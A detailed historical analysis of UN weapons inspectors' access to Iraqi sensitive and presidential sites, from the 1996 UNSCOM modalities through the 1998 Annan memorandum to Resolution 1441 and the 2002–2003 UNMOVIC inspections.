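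Aziz blamed confusion on both sides and offered to attend a visit, which took place on 21 July. The site turned out to be a Special Republican Guard transport and communications facility. The Iraqis accepted that some vehicle movements nearby might have looked suspicious, but said the vehicles had been carrying concrete pillars the size and shape of Scud missiles. UNSCOM asked where the pillars were. In August Iraq refused to show them and again delayed inspectors at the site. It also kept their helicopter away, and at least two vehicles left the area before the inspectors got in.

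Ekeus returned to Baghdad at the end of August. According to his *Letter dated 3 September 1996 from the Executive Chairman* (Ekeus, 1996), the Iraqis blamed the summer's trouble on "confusion and misunderstandings" and reaffirmed their promise of access. Aziz also asked UNSCOM to pause its investigation of concealment, but Ekeus declined. On 4 September, Ekeus told a United Nations press briefing that the Iraqis had not kept their promises.

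The next dispute came in June 1997, when a team set out to inspect sites of the Special Security Organization, the intelligence service and the Special Republican Guard. Iraqi officials refused it entry to one site on 10 June and to two more on 12 June, saying they were following instructions from the highest authority. Iraq also produced only one of the 18 people the team had asked to interview. On 21 June the Council repeated its demand for access in *Resolution 1115 (1997)*. On 1 July Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, took over from Ekeus.

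In September 1997 Iraq broke the freeze three times in five days. The first was on the 13th, the day of the helicopter incident over photographs of moving vehicles. The four inspectors who entered that site reported evidence that documents had been moved or removed. Iraq failed to freeze another site on the 15th. Butler protested to Aziz on the 16th, and Aziz replied the next day that the incidents were small and unintended and that he had given instructions to follow the rules. That same day, a team in central Baghdad had to wait 50 minutes for the senior official to arrive, and during the wait it filmed documents being burned. UNSCOM considered that this had invalidated the inspection, and it could not know what the Iraqis had destroyed.

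Inspectors learned little when they got in. On 29 September they entered the M4 directorate, which ran clandestine operations for the intelligence service and which Iraq had closed to them in June. The director told the chief inspector that his organisation did only research and analysis and had no part in buying banned goods. UNSCOM had information that contradicted him, but Iraq had had more than three months to prepare the building. That same week, the chief inspector offered to apply the 1996 modalities to the three sites that Iraq was calling presidential, and Iraq refused.

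Between April and October 1997, visiting teams carried out more than 170 site inspections and resident monitors more than 700. Iraq refused access six times, or in fewer than one inspection in a hundred, and UNSCOM acknowledged that most inspections had gone ahead without hindrance. The low refusal rate is not very informative because, as Butler's staff put it, "sites differ qualitatively". Most of the visits were by monitors who regularly checked factories and tagged equipment, while UNSCOM had chosen the refused sites because it suspected a connection with concealment. A government could hide an archive by refusing access to just one such site.

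### Butler's verdict and the 1997 revision

Butler visited Baghdad from 12 to 16 December 1997. He told Aziz that the 1996 modalities "had not worked" and needed review, and that Iraq had excluded some sites from them entirely, which nobody had contemplated. Aziz answered by dividing Iraq into five kinds of site. Under his scheme, UNSCOM could inspect normal sites, such as factories and military camps, without restriction. The modalities would apply to "national security" sites, those of the Guard and of the security and intelligence services. Presidential sites were closed. Private property required the owner's permission, which Aziz said the government had no legal authority to request. At foreign premises, UNSCOM would have to deal with the foreigners.

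For national security sites, Aziz accepted three changes:

- More than four inspectors could enter. The chief inspector and the senior Iraqi representative would agree on the number each time, in proportion to the size and complexity of the site.
- Iraq would significantly reduce the delays at these sites and at checkpoints on the roads leading to them.
- As soon as Iraq declared a site sensitive, the chief inspector could go in with an Iraqi escort to make sure that nobody moved or burned anything.

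The last change put an inspector inside during the wait, which dealt with the worst fault in the 1996 rules. One person cannot watch a whole compound, but an inspector inside would have had a good chance of seeing the fires of 17 September. The other changes were weaker. Iraq did not commit to a specific number of minutes, and the need to agree on team size gave it something new to argue about at the gate. Butler had also asked for a guaranteed right to photograph a site under inspection, but the points Aziz accepted do not include it.

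Aziz also made an exception within national security sites for the "most secret rooms", which no inspector could enter. This would have extended the 1992 exemption for one minister's office to rooms in every security building in Iraq.

The Security Council replied on 22 December that it was unacceptable for Iraq to deny access to "any site or category of sites", according to the United Nations' *Presidential Statement Says Failure To Provide Access Unacceptable* (1997). The Council acknowledged that talks on practical arrangements were continuing but did not say whether it approved the three changes. Butler and Aziz planned to try them at once and review them in January.

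### The Baath Party headquarters, December 1998

A year later the two sides disagreed about which version of the rules applied. Iraq had cut back its cooperation in August and October 1998. The Council demanded that it reverse course, and on 14 November Iraq promised to cooperate fully again. Inspectors resumed work three days later. Butler covered the month that followed in a letter of 15 December, which the UN Secretary-General forwarded to the Council (Annan, 1998, *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General*).

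One team visited six places in search of banned items. Iraq declared the first two sensitive but let the inspectors in without conditions. It said the third was a headquarters of the governing Baath Party and that the special procedures of 1996 applied. Butler wrote that UNSCOM had received solid evidence of banned materials there, though he did not describe it. He had told the chief inspector to do whatever he judged necessary for a credible and timely inspection. Butler argued that the old limits had proved ineffective and that Aziz had agreed to new procedures in December 1997. During a long argument, the Iraqis also demanded a formal letter stating what the inspectors were looking for. The team did not get satisfactory access.

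Neither side strictly followed the 1997 revision. Iraq could not fairly invoke the 1996 procedures after agreeing to relax them. But the revision gave the senior Iraqi representative a say in the size of the team, and Butler's instruction left that decision to the chief inspector. Butler had a stronger case under the Council's resolutions, which gave Iraq no say. As UNSCOM's chairman, he could presumably withdraw a courtesy his predecessor had granted. The demand for a letter was the least reasonable part of Iraq's position, because Iraqi officials would have learned from it what to remove, and it might have helped them guess who had informed on them.

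The other three visits also produced little. The former headquarters of the Special Security Organization held no relevant material, and Iraq would not say where the material had gone. Residents let two women inspectors walk briefly through what appeared to be a private house. At the offices of the Military Industrialization Corporation, which Kamel had once headed, a small team concluded that the Iraqis had been expecting it. Butler cancelled the remaining searches and told the Council that UNSCOM could not carry out its disarmament work.

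The IAEA reported that Iraq had given it the cooperation it needed during the same four weeks. Annan thought the picture was mixed and offered the Council three options, including giving Iraq more time. The United States and Britain began air strikes on Iraq the next day.

### Whether Ekeus made a good bargain

Ekeus told the Iraq Inquiry that the 1996 rules had guaranteed inspections of sensitive sites. He said that they involved some delay but that UNSCOM kept control of each facility by watching its entrances and exits and flying over it. The US Department of Defense accepted that Ekeus had believed he had no other way to make Iraq comply, but it concluded that Iraq then used the rules to delay and limit access to security facilities and ministries.

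Ekeus's account of the choice he faced in June 1996 is persuasive. Iraq had just refused inspectors access to four of six sites, and the Council had just passed a resolution that did not threaten force. Without the rules, he would probably have faced more refusals. After he issued them, inspectors got into some security buildings, including the M4 directorate, and the 50-minute wait of September 1997 was much shorter than any of the delays of March 1996. The Department of Defense assessment does not address what Iraq would have done without the rules. Iraq had kept inspectors waiting for 17 hours before the rules existed, so it hardly needed them to cause delay.

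His claim about control is weaker. Watching the gates did not protect the documents inside, just as it had not at the Ministry of Agriculture, and 50 minutes was long enough to burn some. The guarantee also covered less than he said. He gave presidential palaces as an example of the sites it opened, but in December 1997 Aziz told Butler that Iraq would never accept special arrangements for them.

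The rules made delay look more legitimate. Inspectors now had to wait at the gate for a senior official, and they could not tell whether he was stuck in traffic or giving his colleagues time to remove evidence. Ekeus was probably right to offer special procedures, but he should have insisted on a time limit and on having an inspector inside from the start. Butler obtained a promise of immediate entry for an inspector eighteen months later, but Iraq had already closed the presidential sites to all inspections.

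## Iraq's presidential sites, 1997 to 1998

Iraq never accepted that the 1996 modalities applied to its presidential sites. It turned inspectors away from three of them in the autumn of 1997 and barred inspectors from all of them that December. The United States came close to bombing Iraq before the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, negotiated separate rules for eight compounds. By the time inspectors entered in late March 1998, the buildings were almost empty.

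### Five categories of site

The five categories that Tariq Aziz described to Butler in December 1997 covered every place in Iraq. UNSCOM's report of the meeting gives these details:

| Category | What Iraq put in it | Access for inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Factories, military camps and warehouses, places where banned work had or may have taken place | Unrestricted |
| National security | Sites of the Republican Guard, the Special Republican Guard and the intelligence and security agencies | Under the modalities, but never to the "most secret rooms" |
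| Presidential and sovereign | Places where the head of state lived, worked or took holidays, and the headquarters of ministries | None, on the ground or from the air |
| Civilian | Private homes and other private property | Only with the owner's permission |
| Foreign | Embassies, diplomats' homes, foreign companies, Arab international organisations | Whatever UNSCOM could arrange with the occupants |

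Aziz's scheme sorted places mainly by who used them, whereas inspectors cared about what might be inside. If UNSCOM suspected that a palace held missile files, the palace would count as both "presidential" and "normal", the category for places where banned work may have occurred. Aziz did not say which label would prevail, but Iraqi guards would have applied it.

Butler could not find out how large the presidential category was. The Iraqis said only that the sites all had gates and high walls and that nobody could inspect or overfly them "under any circumstances". This was a *self-judging exemption*, one that applies whenever the state invoking it says it does. The rule on ministries was also easy to exploit. It closed their headquarters to inspectors but not their branches, so Iraq could keep files from inspectors by moving them from a branch to headquarters, which could be done in an afternoon.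 Inside the security sites, Iraq would presumably have decided which rooms were the most secret.

After Aziz ruled out special arrangements for the presidential sites, Butler asked for a list or a map so that the Security Council could at least see how much Iraq was excluding. Aziz replied that a map would help the United States bomb the sites, and that he would supply one only if the Council's president guaranteed in writing that this would never happen. The fear of bombing was reasonable, since allied aircraft had struck Iraq in 1993 and would do so again within a year. But Aziz also said that everybody, including local diplomats, knew where the sites were. If so, a map would have been of little use to an air force.

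Aziz based his legal justification on a Council statement of 3 December, which had referred to respect for Iraq's national security, sovereignty and dignity. UNSCOM had used similar words since 1994 to describe how its inspectors would behave, but Aziz was now using them to limit where the inspectors could go.

### The crisis of January and February 1998

On 13 January Iraq blocked an UNSCOM team led by an American, Scott Ritter, objecting to its members' nationalities. Butler returned to Baghdad on 19 January, and this time Aziz was more specific. The United Nations' *Letter dated 22 January 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998) records him as saying that there were eight presidential sites, in four provinces, and that the only other "sovereign" sites were the ministry headquarters. Each presidential site was a compound that included everything inside its perimeter wall. Aziz again refused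 to provide a map.

Butler suggested that inspectors follow special procedures in the buildings where the president lived and worked, and the ordinary rules for sensitive sites in the surrounding warehouses and grounds. This was a sensible offer, because a president has a much stronger claim to privacy in his bedroom than in a warehouse. Aziz instead asked UNSCOM to stay away from all the sites until April, when he would be willing to discuss them but promised nothing more.

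He also asked whether UNSCOM really believed that Iraq would hide anthrax or nerve agent in the president's residences, and whether Iraq wouldn't already have moved them, given the uproar. This was a poor argument against inspection because it did not explain how a visit would harm Iraq. But he was right that anything hidden was probably gone by then, including documents and computer data, which *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites* describes as UNSCOM's main target in the compounds.

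The United States and Britain prepared to attack. According to Diamond and Leklem, the force assembled in the Gulf by mid-February included 400 combat aircraft, 20 warships and more than 30,000 service personnel. Russia and China opposed the use of force. France said it would not block it but still wanted a diplomatic solution.

British officials meanwhile gave large and inconsistent figures for the palaces. One minister told Parliament on 13 January that Saddam Hussein had 45, and eight days later another said 71. An MP asked for the evidence, and Hansard's *Presidential Palaces (Iraq)* records the answer that Iraq had given UNSCOM "various figures" for sites with little or no access. According to The Independent's *Iraq Crisis*, a British military source claimed that one palace covered nearly 25 square kilometres.

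### The survey of the eight compounds

CBS News' *U.N. Team Arrives In Iraq* reported that France proposed sending surveyors so that all sides would at least agree on the sites' locations and sizes. Staffan de Mistura, a UN official, arrived in mid-February with two Austrian surveyors, and two UNSCOM staff joined them in Baghdad. Annan (1998) later sent their report to the Council in *Letter dated 25 February 1998 from the Secretary-General*.

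The eight compounds covered about 31.5 square kilometres, including 10.2 square kilometres of artificial lakes. Radwaniyah, in Baghdad, was the largest at 17.8 square kilometres. De Mistura told a United Nations press briefing on 25 February 1998 that the sites contained about 1,058 structures, including temporary ones. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that the total area was half what Butler's team had estimated.

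Most of the compounds looked like places for entertaining. The surveyors described guesthouses, villas for visiting dignitaries, and lakes with decorative islands. An UNSCOM spokesman had said that the sites had barracks and industrial facilities, but the surveyors did not mention industrial facilities in their report and found no barracks or large office buildings at seven of the eight sites. The exception was the Republican Palace site in Baghdad, which had a main building covering about 33,000 square metres, offices for the staff who ran the government's daily business, and a headquarters for the Presidential Battalion.

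De Mistura said that the Council seemed "quite convinced" that this part of the problem was no longer ambiguous. He was too optimistic. Iraq had never published an area or a map to check the results against, and the surveyors recorded the boundaries that Iraqi officials showed them. They did not look for other presidential sites and ran out of time to plot every building. A few weeks later, inspectors had to correct the boundaries of four sites.

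The survey also casts some doubt on Aziz's reason for refusing a map. Iraq gave the surveyors maps, let them take 523 photographs and admitted them to every building they asked to see. Annan then let delegations consult the photographs and coordinates at UN headquarters. Iraq may have decided that sharing the coordinates was less dangerous than provoking an immediate attack. But it had let two UNSCOM staff into the buildings as surveyors, so it probably objected less to the presence of foreigners than to their having a right to search.

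### The memorandum and the March procedures

Annan flew to Baghdad on 20 February and signed a memorandum of understanding with Aziz on 23 February. He said later that access to the compounds had taken the longest to negotiate and that he had settled it directly with Saddam Hussein. The memorandum, which Annan included in a letter of 25 February, has seven short paragraphs and an annex naming the eight sites. *Letter dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998) contains the working rules, which Annan drew up under the memorandum without Iraq's signature.

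In the memorandum, Iraq accepts all the Council's relevant resolutions and promises "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access". In return, UNSCOM agrees to respect Iraq's legitimate concerns about "national security, sovereignty and dignity". Like the joint statement of June 1996, the memorandum does not define "legitimate". Michael Eisenstadt, an analyst at the Washington Institute, warned the next day in *Assessing the UN-Iraq Accord* (1998) that this wording gave Iraq an excuse for obstruction. Under the March procedures, however, inspectors had to consider any Iraqi comments about entering a particular building but made the final decision themselves.

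Visits to the eight sites required a Special Group of senior diplomats, whom Annan appointed, and experts from UNSCOM and the IAEA. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat in charge of disarmament at the UN, headed it as commissioner. For each visit, UNSCOM or the IAEA chose the experts and the team leader, and Dhanapala chose at least two diplomats. The diplomats were there to observe whether both sides acted in good faith, and they had no power to halt an inspection. Butler objected when a reporter at a UN briefing on 26 February 1998 called them chaperons.

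Butler and the head of the IAEA decided whether a visit was necessary, when it would happen, and when to tell Iraq. Dhanapala then notified Iraq that a team of a given size intended to enter a presidential site. The procedures set no minimum notice, so they allowed him to notify Iraq when the team was already at the gate.

Dhanapala reported to Butler, who passed the reports through Annan to the Council. Butler called these lines of authority clear, but Dhanapala could also take anything that arose from the diplomats' work directly to Annan. Iraq might therefore have been able to bypass the inspectors by persuading a diplomat to take up its complaint.

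The fifth paragraph applied UNSCOM's existing procedures to the rest of Iraq. This reopened the ministry headquarters that Aziz had closed to inspectors in December. It may have been Annan's most valuable gain, because a working ministry was more likely to hold files than a lakeside guesthouse. In the second week of March, inspectors entered the Ministry of Defence for the first time, under the modalities revised in December 1997. Butler reported that Iraq gave them full access.

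Iraq got little on sanctions. Under the memorandum, Annan would only tell the Council that Iraq wanted them lifted. On 2 March the Council unanimously endorsed the memorandum in *Resolution 1154 (1998)* and warned that any violation would have the "severest consequences". The United Nations' *Acting Under Chapter VII, Security Council Endorses Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) shows that members disagreed about what this meant. The American ambassador, Bill Richardson, said that the consequences would follow any attempt to give less than unrestricted access. China stressed that the resolution did not automatically authorise force, and Russia said that the Council would have to decide on any further action. Japan, which had sponsored the text with Britain, agreed that it did not address automatic action. Iraq therefore could not be sure whether a refusal would lead to air strikes or to further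 discussion in the Council.

### The visits of March and April 1998

In late March Butler told reporters in Baghdad that the first visits would probably take place within ten days, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. Dhanapala delivered the formal notice on 25 March, and the group entered Radwaniyah the next day and had visited all eight sites by 2 April. *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998) forwarded accounts by Dhanapala and by Charles Duelfer, Butler's American deputy, who led the experts. The group included 20 diplomats and 77 listed experts, although *UNSCOM Completes First Inspections at 'Presidential Sites'* (Leklem, 1998) puts the UNSCOM contingent at 88.

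The inspectors were making a baseline survey, which Duelfer stressed was not a search. They recorded where each building was and what it was for, so that later teams would know where to look. They went through about 1,000 buildings in seven days of visits. If the three entry teams each worked ten hours a day, each team had less than 13 minutes per building, including the time to walk to the next one. Iraqi escorts often outnumbered the inspectors five to one inside the buildings, and the inspectors sometimes had to ask them to wait outside.

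Iraqi officials were fairly cooperative. When keys were missing, they often broke down doors, including steel ones. They allowed soil sampling and spot checks of computers, and at Tharthar they offered to move air-defence batteries farther away to clear up a boundary question. But they let UNSCOM's helicopter land inside the compounds only once, and they objected on security grounds to sketches of buildings and to satellite positioning equipment. These objections had some merit, because a detailed floor plan with coordinates could help someone planning to kill the president.

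The worst dispute was over aerial photography. Duelfer would not continue without it, and Iraq appealed to Annan's representatives and then to Annan himself, who backed the inspectors. Iraq then gave way. Duelfer still worried that chief inspectors would lose authority if Iraq could appeal their decisions. He also complained that some diplomats had occasionally argued Iraq's side against UNSCOM's experts.

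The inspectors found almost nothing in the buildings. Those outside Baghdad had no documents or computers. In Baghdad, a few government offices still had both, but Iraq had emptied most of the buildings, including the president's part of the Republican Palace. Iraqi officials said they had emptied them because they expected a military strike.

This explanation is believable. With 400 combat aircraft in the region, a careful official would have moved the files whether or not they mentioned missiles. The threat of force had helped open the compounds, but it had also given Iraq an innocent reason to empty them, and inspectors could not tell whether Iraq had removed evidence too.

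Aziz claimed vindication in a television interview on 21 April, saying that Iraq had asked the inspectors to test air, soil, water and even leaves for traces of chemical and biological weapons, and that "the result was zero". UN officials replied that the visits were preliminary and that they had not yet decided whether anyone had used the sites for such weapons, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Iraq-UN Agreement Under Early Pressure* (1998). Clean samples would have been some evidence against claims that the palaces stored weapons, but they could not show whether someone had kept an archive there.

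### Whether inspectors could return

While the two sides were correcting the boundaries, Duelfer's team asked Iraq to give 24 hours' notice before changing them again. Lieutenant-General Amer Rashid, the oil minister, refused to put this in writing because it would imply that UNSCOM had a continuing right to enter. He thought Iraq had agreed only to visits over a limited period, while Duelfer thought long-term monitoring would require access for as long as it lasted. The two sides dropped the clause and signed the new boundaries.

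The text of the memorandum favours Duelfer, because it covers "initial and subsequent entries" for UNSCOM's mandated tasks and sets no end date. A footnote to the March procedures lists long-term monitoring among those tasks, although Iraq could reply that it had never signed the procedures. Annan, who had negotiated the memorandum, said on 16 April that it allowed UNSCOM to return repeatedly. Butler told the Council the same month that inspectors would use this right.

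Iraq did not concede the point, and on 27 April it sent Annan six pages of observations on Duelfer's account (United Nations, *Letter dated 27 April 1998 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, 1998). The Security Council settled the question only in 2002, when it cancelled the special arrangements.

### What the deal gained and what it cost

The memorandum put inspectors inside the compounds, which bombing would not have done. According to Diamond and Leklem, the US government had at first talked of using force to compel access, but by late January it said the aim of force would be to damage Iraq's weapons plants and its ability to threaten its neighbours. The memorandum postponed air strikes for almost ten months. Butler, who had offered Iraq special procedures in January, said the memorandum strengthened UNSCOM.

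Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the US Senate, complained that "it is always possible to get a deal if you give enough away". Eisenstadt made more specific predictions, and some of them proved right. He expected Iraq to conclude that obstruction worked and to provoke another crisis soon, and Iraq cut back its cooperation that August. He also asked whether every inspector would need a diplomat at his side before opening a closet. Iraq did insist on having a diplomat in each building, although the procedures did not require it. Duelfer agreed for this mission only, because bringing in enough diplomats for several teams would alert Iraq to a surprise inspection. Eisenstadt also thought Annan would be too committed to the deal to find fault with Iraq, but Annan sided with the inspectors on aerial photography and return visits.

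The extra month of advance notice probably hurt the inspections little, though critics could also object to it. Iraq had over a month between signing the memorandum and the first visit, partly because Annan had to write the procedures and recruit the diplomats. But Iraq had first refused entry to presidential sites six months before the visit, and a competent official could have removed an archive long before Annan arrived.

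A more serious fault was that the memorandum did not freeze the sites during that month. A freeze would have been very hard to enforce across a thousand buildings, but a written ban would have required Iraq to explain itself before it moved its papers out of the way of the bombs, and UNSCOM could have asked to see where they went.

The dispute also held up the rest of UNSCOM's work. In the United Nations' *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998), Butler wrote that UNSCOM had made virtually no progress in verifying disarmament because of the four-month crisis, and that if Iraq had intended this, it had largely succeeded. Iraq had also hoped to get sanctions lifted that spring, but when the Council reviewed them on 27 April, it could not agree on any change.

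## Resolution 1441 and the end of the presidential-site exemption

Weapons inspections in Iraq stopped for almost four years after the air strikes of December 1998. The Security Council created UNMOVIC a year later, but Iraq refused to let it in until the autumn of 2002. Iraq then agreed to open its sensitive sites on ordinary terms but kept the special rules for its eight presidential compounds. The Council cancelled those rules in Resolution 1441 on 8 November, and on 3 December inspectors entered a palace about seven minutes after they reached the gate.

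### The offer and the Vienna talks

On 16 September 2002 Iraq's foreign minister wrote to Annan that inspectors could return without conditions. In *An Update on Inspection*, Blix (2003) attributed the offer to appeals from Annan and Arab governments, and to pressure from the United States and others. However, RFE/RL reported that Iraq was promising access under its existing agreements with the UN, which included the 1998 memorandum on presidential sites.

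Blix met Iraqi officials the next day and gave them a list of practical matters to settle, including where the inspectors would land, according to UN News' *Chief UN weapons inspector briefs Security Council on recent talks* (2002). The two sides settled most of these in Vienna at the end of the month. In a joint press statement published by the IAEA (2002), Iraq accepted all the inspection rights in all the relevant Council resolutions. Blix told reporters that every site was open to immediate access but that the 1998 memorandum still applied to the presidential ones, according to Scoop's *UN, Iraq end two days of talks on practical arrangements*. Iraq could accept all the relevant resolutions and still keep its exemption because one of them, Resolution 1154, had endorsed the memorandum.

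The Vienna talks effectively ended the 1996 modalities for sensitive sites other than presidential ones. Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, set out the results in an 8 October letter to the Iraqi negotiator, General Amir al-Saadi. The inspectors would decide how many of them entered a site, based on its size and complexity. Aziz had accepted the same criteria in December 1997, but with an Iraqi official sharing the decision. At undeclared sites that nobody had inspected before, the inspectors would give notice only when they arrived. On presidential sites, Blix and ElBaradei wrote only that if the ordinary rules came to apply there, inspectors would behave with the same professionalism.

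Iraq had still not confirmed the letter when the Council voted a month later. Britain had by then decided that a new resolution was "essential", according to the Iraq Inquiry.

### What the resolution changed

All fifteen members of the Security Council voted for Resolution 1441, the full text of which is in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002). The resolution made the letter of 8 October binding whether or not Iraq confirmed it. It also gave inspectors the same rights at presidential sites as everywhere else, "notwithstanding the provisions of resolution 1154 (1998)".

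Both parts of that rule were necessary. Because access was now equal, inspectors no longer had to bring diplomats or give advance notice, and Iraq gained nothing by calling a building presidential. The reference to Resolution 1154 stopped Iraq from arguing that the special rules had survived. Without it, Iraq could reasonably have argued this, because the 1998 memorandum had combined a promise of unrestricted access with special procedures for eight sites.

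The Council also strengthened the site freeze. The 1996 version had stopped movement only inside the site. Inspectors could now declare an exclusion zone that included the surrounding area and roads, and Iraq had to suspend all ground and air movement within it. Iraqi guards still had to enforce the freeze, but by late January UNMOVIC had eight helicopters, which it used to watch traffic around large sites.

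The resolution gave inspectors several other powers that addressed old disputes. UNMOVIC and the IAEA would choose their own teams, so Iraq could no longer bargain over inspectors' nationalities as it had at the Ministry of Agriculture. Inspectors could take documents out of the country without having their baggage searched. They could also interview anyone in private, inside or outside Iraq, and help a witness's family to leave.

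Paragraph 4 provides that false statements or omissions in Iraq's declarations "and" failure to comply and cooperate fully "shall constitute a further material breach". Read literally, the "and" requires both faults, but the UN's own press summary treated a false declaration as a breach by itself. The literal reading also works badly for access, because Iraq could have refused inspectors entry to every site without committing a further breach unless someone proved its declaration false, which nobody could have done from outside. The wording mattered less in practice because Blix and ElBaradei had to report any interference immediately and the Council had to meet as soon as they did.

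The Council again left open who could respond with force. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, said the resolution contained no "hidden triggers" but did not stop any state from acting to defend itself or enforce UN resolutions. Russia and China stressed that only the two inspectorates could report a violation. Iraq accepted the resolution on 13 November, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002), and inspections began two weeks later.

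### The first palace inspection

The most precise account of the visit to the Sajud palace in Baghdad on 3 December is Iraq's log, which Aldouri (2002) sent to the Council in *Identical letters dated 3 December 2002 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*. The UNMOVIC and IAEA teams left their headquarters at about 8.30 and reached the palace at 8.55, with a second group at the rear gate. They asked to enter at 9.00 and received approval two minutes later. They split into six groups, went through all the buildings, surveyed the rooms for radiation and left at 10.30.

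Outside accounts largely agree. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that a guard first told the inspectors he was waiting for orders, and that the visit lasted an hour and three-quarters. According to the IAEA's *News Update on Iraq Inspections* (2002), the inspectors froze the site but let senior Iraqi officials in, and could reach every part of it without difficulty. The inspectors announced no finds.

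General Hossam Mohammed Amin, Iraq's chief liaison officer, said that day that "the inspectors were happy", according to PBS NewsHour's *U.N. Inspectors Visit Iraqi Palace* (2002). The next day he called the entry unjustified and unnecessary but said Iraq would not try to restrict the inspectors. In a letter to the Council, Iraq asked what weapons the inspectors had been looking for, since none wore masks or protective clothing, and warned UNMOVIC against becoming a "spying eye" for the United States, Britain and Israel.

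The point about masks was fair if the inspectors were looking for nerve agent, but they did not need masks to look for documents. They also had good reason to test their new right early, before an urgent search depended on it. Iraq also protested that hundreds of guests had attended a Ramadan banquet at the palace two days earlier. The banquet made the palace an unlikely weapons store, but it also weakened the old argument that the palaces were too sensitive for outsiders.

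Inspectors visited a second palace in Baghdad in mid-January and spent four hours searching it, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. Inspectors Visit Presidential Palace*. A palace official said they had searched residential buildings and the offices of a war veterans' agency.

### Access up to March 2003

UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before it left, and the IAEA carried out 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003). Blix told the Council on 27 January that inspectors had entered every site they wanted to see, and had done so promptly with one exception, which he did not name. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), which covers the first three months, describes access as prompt in "virtually all cases" and records no convincing evidence that Iraq had known of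 any visit in advance. Inspectors worked on Fridays and on Christmas Day, and Blix concluded that there had been no sanctuaries "in space" or "in time".

Some friction remained. At a guesthouse in Al Rashidiya, a team spent 20 minutes discussing procedure at the gate, according to UN News' *Iraq*. That was far less than the 17 hours of March 1996. Iraqi escorts sometimes outnumbered inspectors five to one, until the two sides agreed in January to a ratio of about one to one. Crowds also demonstrated at inspection sites, which Blix thought unlikely in Iraq without official encouragement.

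The totals also make the inspections look slightly more thorough than they were. According to the Iraq Inquiry, most visits in the first six weeks were meant to familiarise new inspectors with the sites, and some were superficial, though they became longer and more intrusive from early January. Only 88 of UNMOVIC's 411 sites were new. UNSCOM had also got into nearly every site in 1997, but the few refusals had mattered most. The record of 2002 and 2003 is more impressive because it includes no such refusals. Inspectors entered palaces, military camps and private houses, which Iraq had once closed or restricted.

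### The text and the threat

Iraq had defied very similar demands for access in 1991 and 1996, so the wording of Resolution 1441 cannot by itself explain why Iraq complied this time. The threat of invasion probably explains most of the change. Iraq made its September offer before the Security Council adopted the resolution, and by mid-January the United States was sending about 100,000 troops to the Gulf.

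The dispute over surveillance flights supports the same conclusion. From November the resolution gave inspectors free use of reconnaissance aircraft, but Iraq would not guarantee the safety of an American U-2 unless UNMOVIC met extra conditions. Iraq gave way on 10 February, and the first flight took place a week later. The resolution had not changed in those three months, but an invasion had come much closer. Blix's critical report of 27 January may have helped change Iraq's position, though Iraq had reason to fear a bad report mainly because of what the United States might do next. According to the United Nations, some Council members said at a meeting on 7 March that Iraq had taken its recent steps only because war was imminent. Blix spoke of an Iraqi attitude "induced by continued outside pressure".

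The resolution's text still made a difference. The United States had also assembled a large force in February 1998, yet Iraq opened the palaces only after more than a month and with diplomats present. That comparison is inexact, because invasion is a greater threat than bombing. Autumn 2002 provides better evidence. By September the threat was strong enough to make Iraq agree to the inspectors' return, but the rules for presidential sites stayed in force until the Council cancelled them. After that, team leaders no longer had to negotiate entry at a palace gate.

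Compliance may also have been easier for Iraq because it had less to hide than in 1991. Investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the 2003 invasion.

Resolution 1441 and the threat behind it produced few private interviews. By late January UNMOVIC had asked to see 11 people alone, and all of them had insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on meeting at the offices of Iraq's monitoring directorate. By the time the inspectors left, they had held 14 of the 54 private interviews they had requested. Some of those who agreed still wanted the interview taped, and Blix suspected they wanted proof that they had told the inspectors nothing the government would dislike. Iraq could order guards to open gates, but scientists who feared the government were unlikely to speak freely just because it told them to.

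Relying on an army also left the inspectors short of time. Blix said on 7 March that the remaining work would take months, but President Bush had said in January that time was running out. According to the New Statesman, Blix told the Iraq Inquiry in 2010 that military pressure could have helped to complete the inspections, but he doubted that 250,000 men were needed. A smaller force would probably have been easier to keep in place, though it is impossible to know whether it would have frightened Iraq enough.

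### Process and substance

On 27 January Blix told the Council that Iraq had done "rather well" on *process*, which meant opening sites promptly and helping with flights, offices and other practical matters. But he said it was "not enough to open doors". Iraq also had to cooperate on *substance*, by declaring its weapons programmes fully and then either handing over what was left or providing evidence that nothing was. Blix did not think Iraq had yet decided to do this.

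Iraq's UN ambassador said that inspectors had repeatedly visited and sampled every site named by the United States and Britain, and that the results proved Iraq was "clear of weapons of mass destruction", RFE/RL reported. The clean results were good evidence against those allegations. But in January, in remarks published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, Blix had already warned that prompt access did not rule out stocks at other sites, underground or in vehicles.

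Inspectors faced a further difficulty because entering a building showed them only what was there that day, while much of the dispute was about weapons that Iraq admitted making and said it had destroyed, without witnesses, in 1991. For example, an UNSCOM inspector had found an Iraqi air force document in a safe in 1998, but Iraqi escorts had taken it from her. Iraq now gave it to UNMOVIC. The document indicated that the air force had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, while Iraq had declared 19,500. The other 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, and inspectors could not find out what had happened to them by visiting empty warehouses.

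Iraq's declaration of 7 December was its main chance to answer such questions. It was about 12,000 pages long, most of them reprinted from earlier documents. Iraq also resubmitted a 1999 paper but left out a table showing imports of about 650 kilograms of bacterial growth medium, enough to produce about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Because the pages had been renumbered, Blix thought the omission was deliberate.

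Inspectors did sometimes find new evidence when they had access. In a scientist's home, they found about 3,000 pages of documents, many on enriching uranium with lasers. Iraq said researchers sometimes took work home. Blix suspected that officials were placing papers in private homes to make them harder to find. If so, opening the palaces and ministries would only have made private homes more attractive as hiding places.

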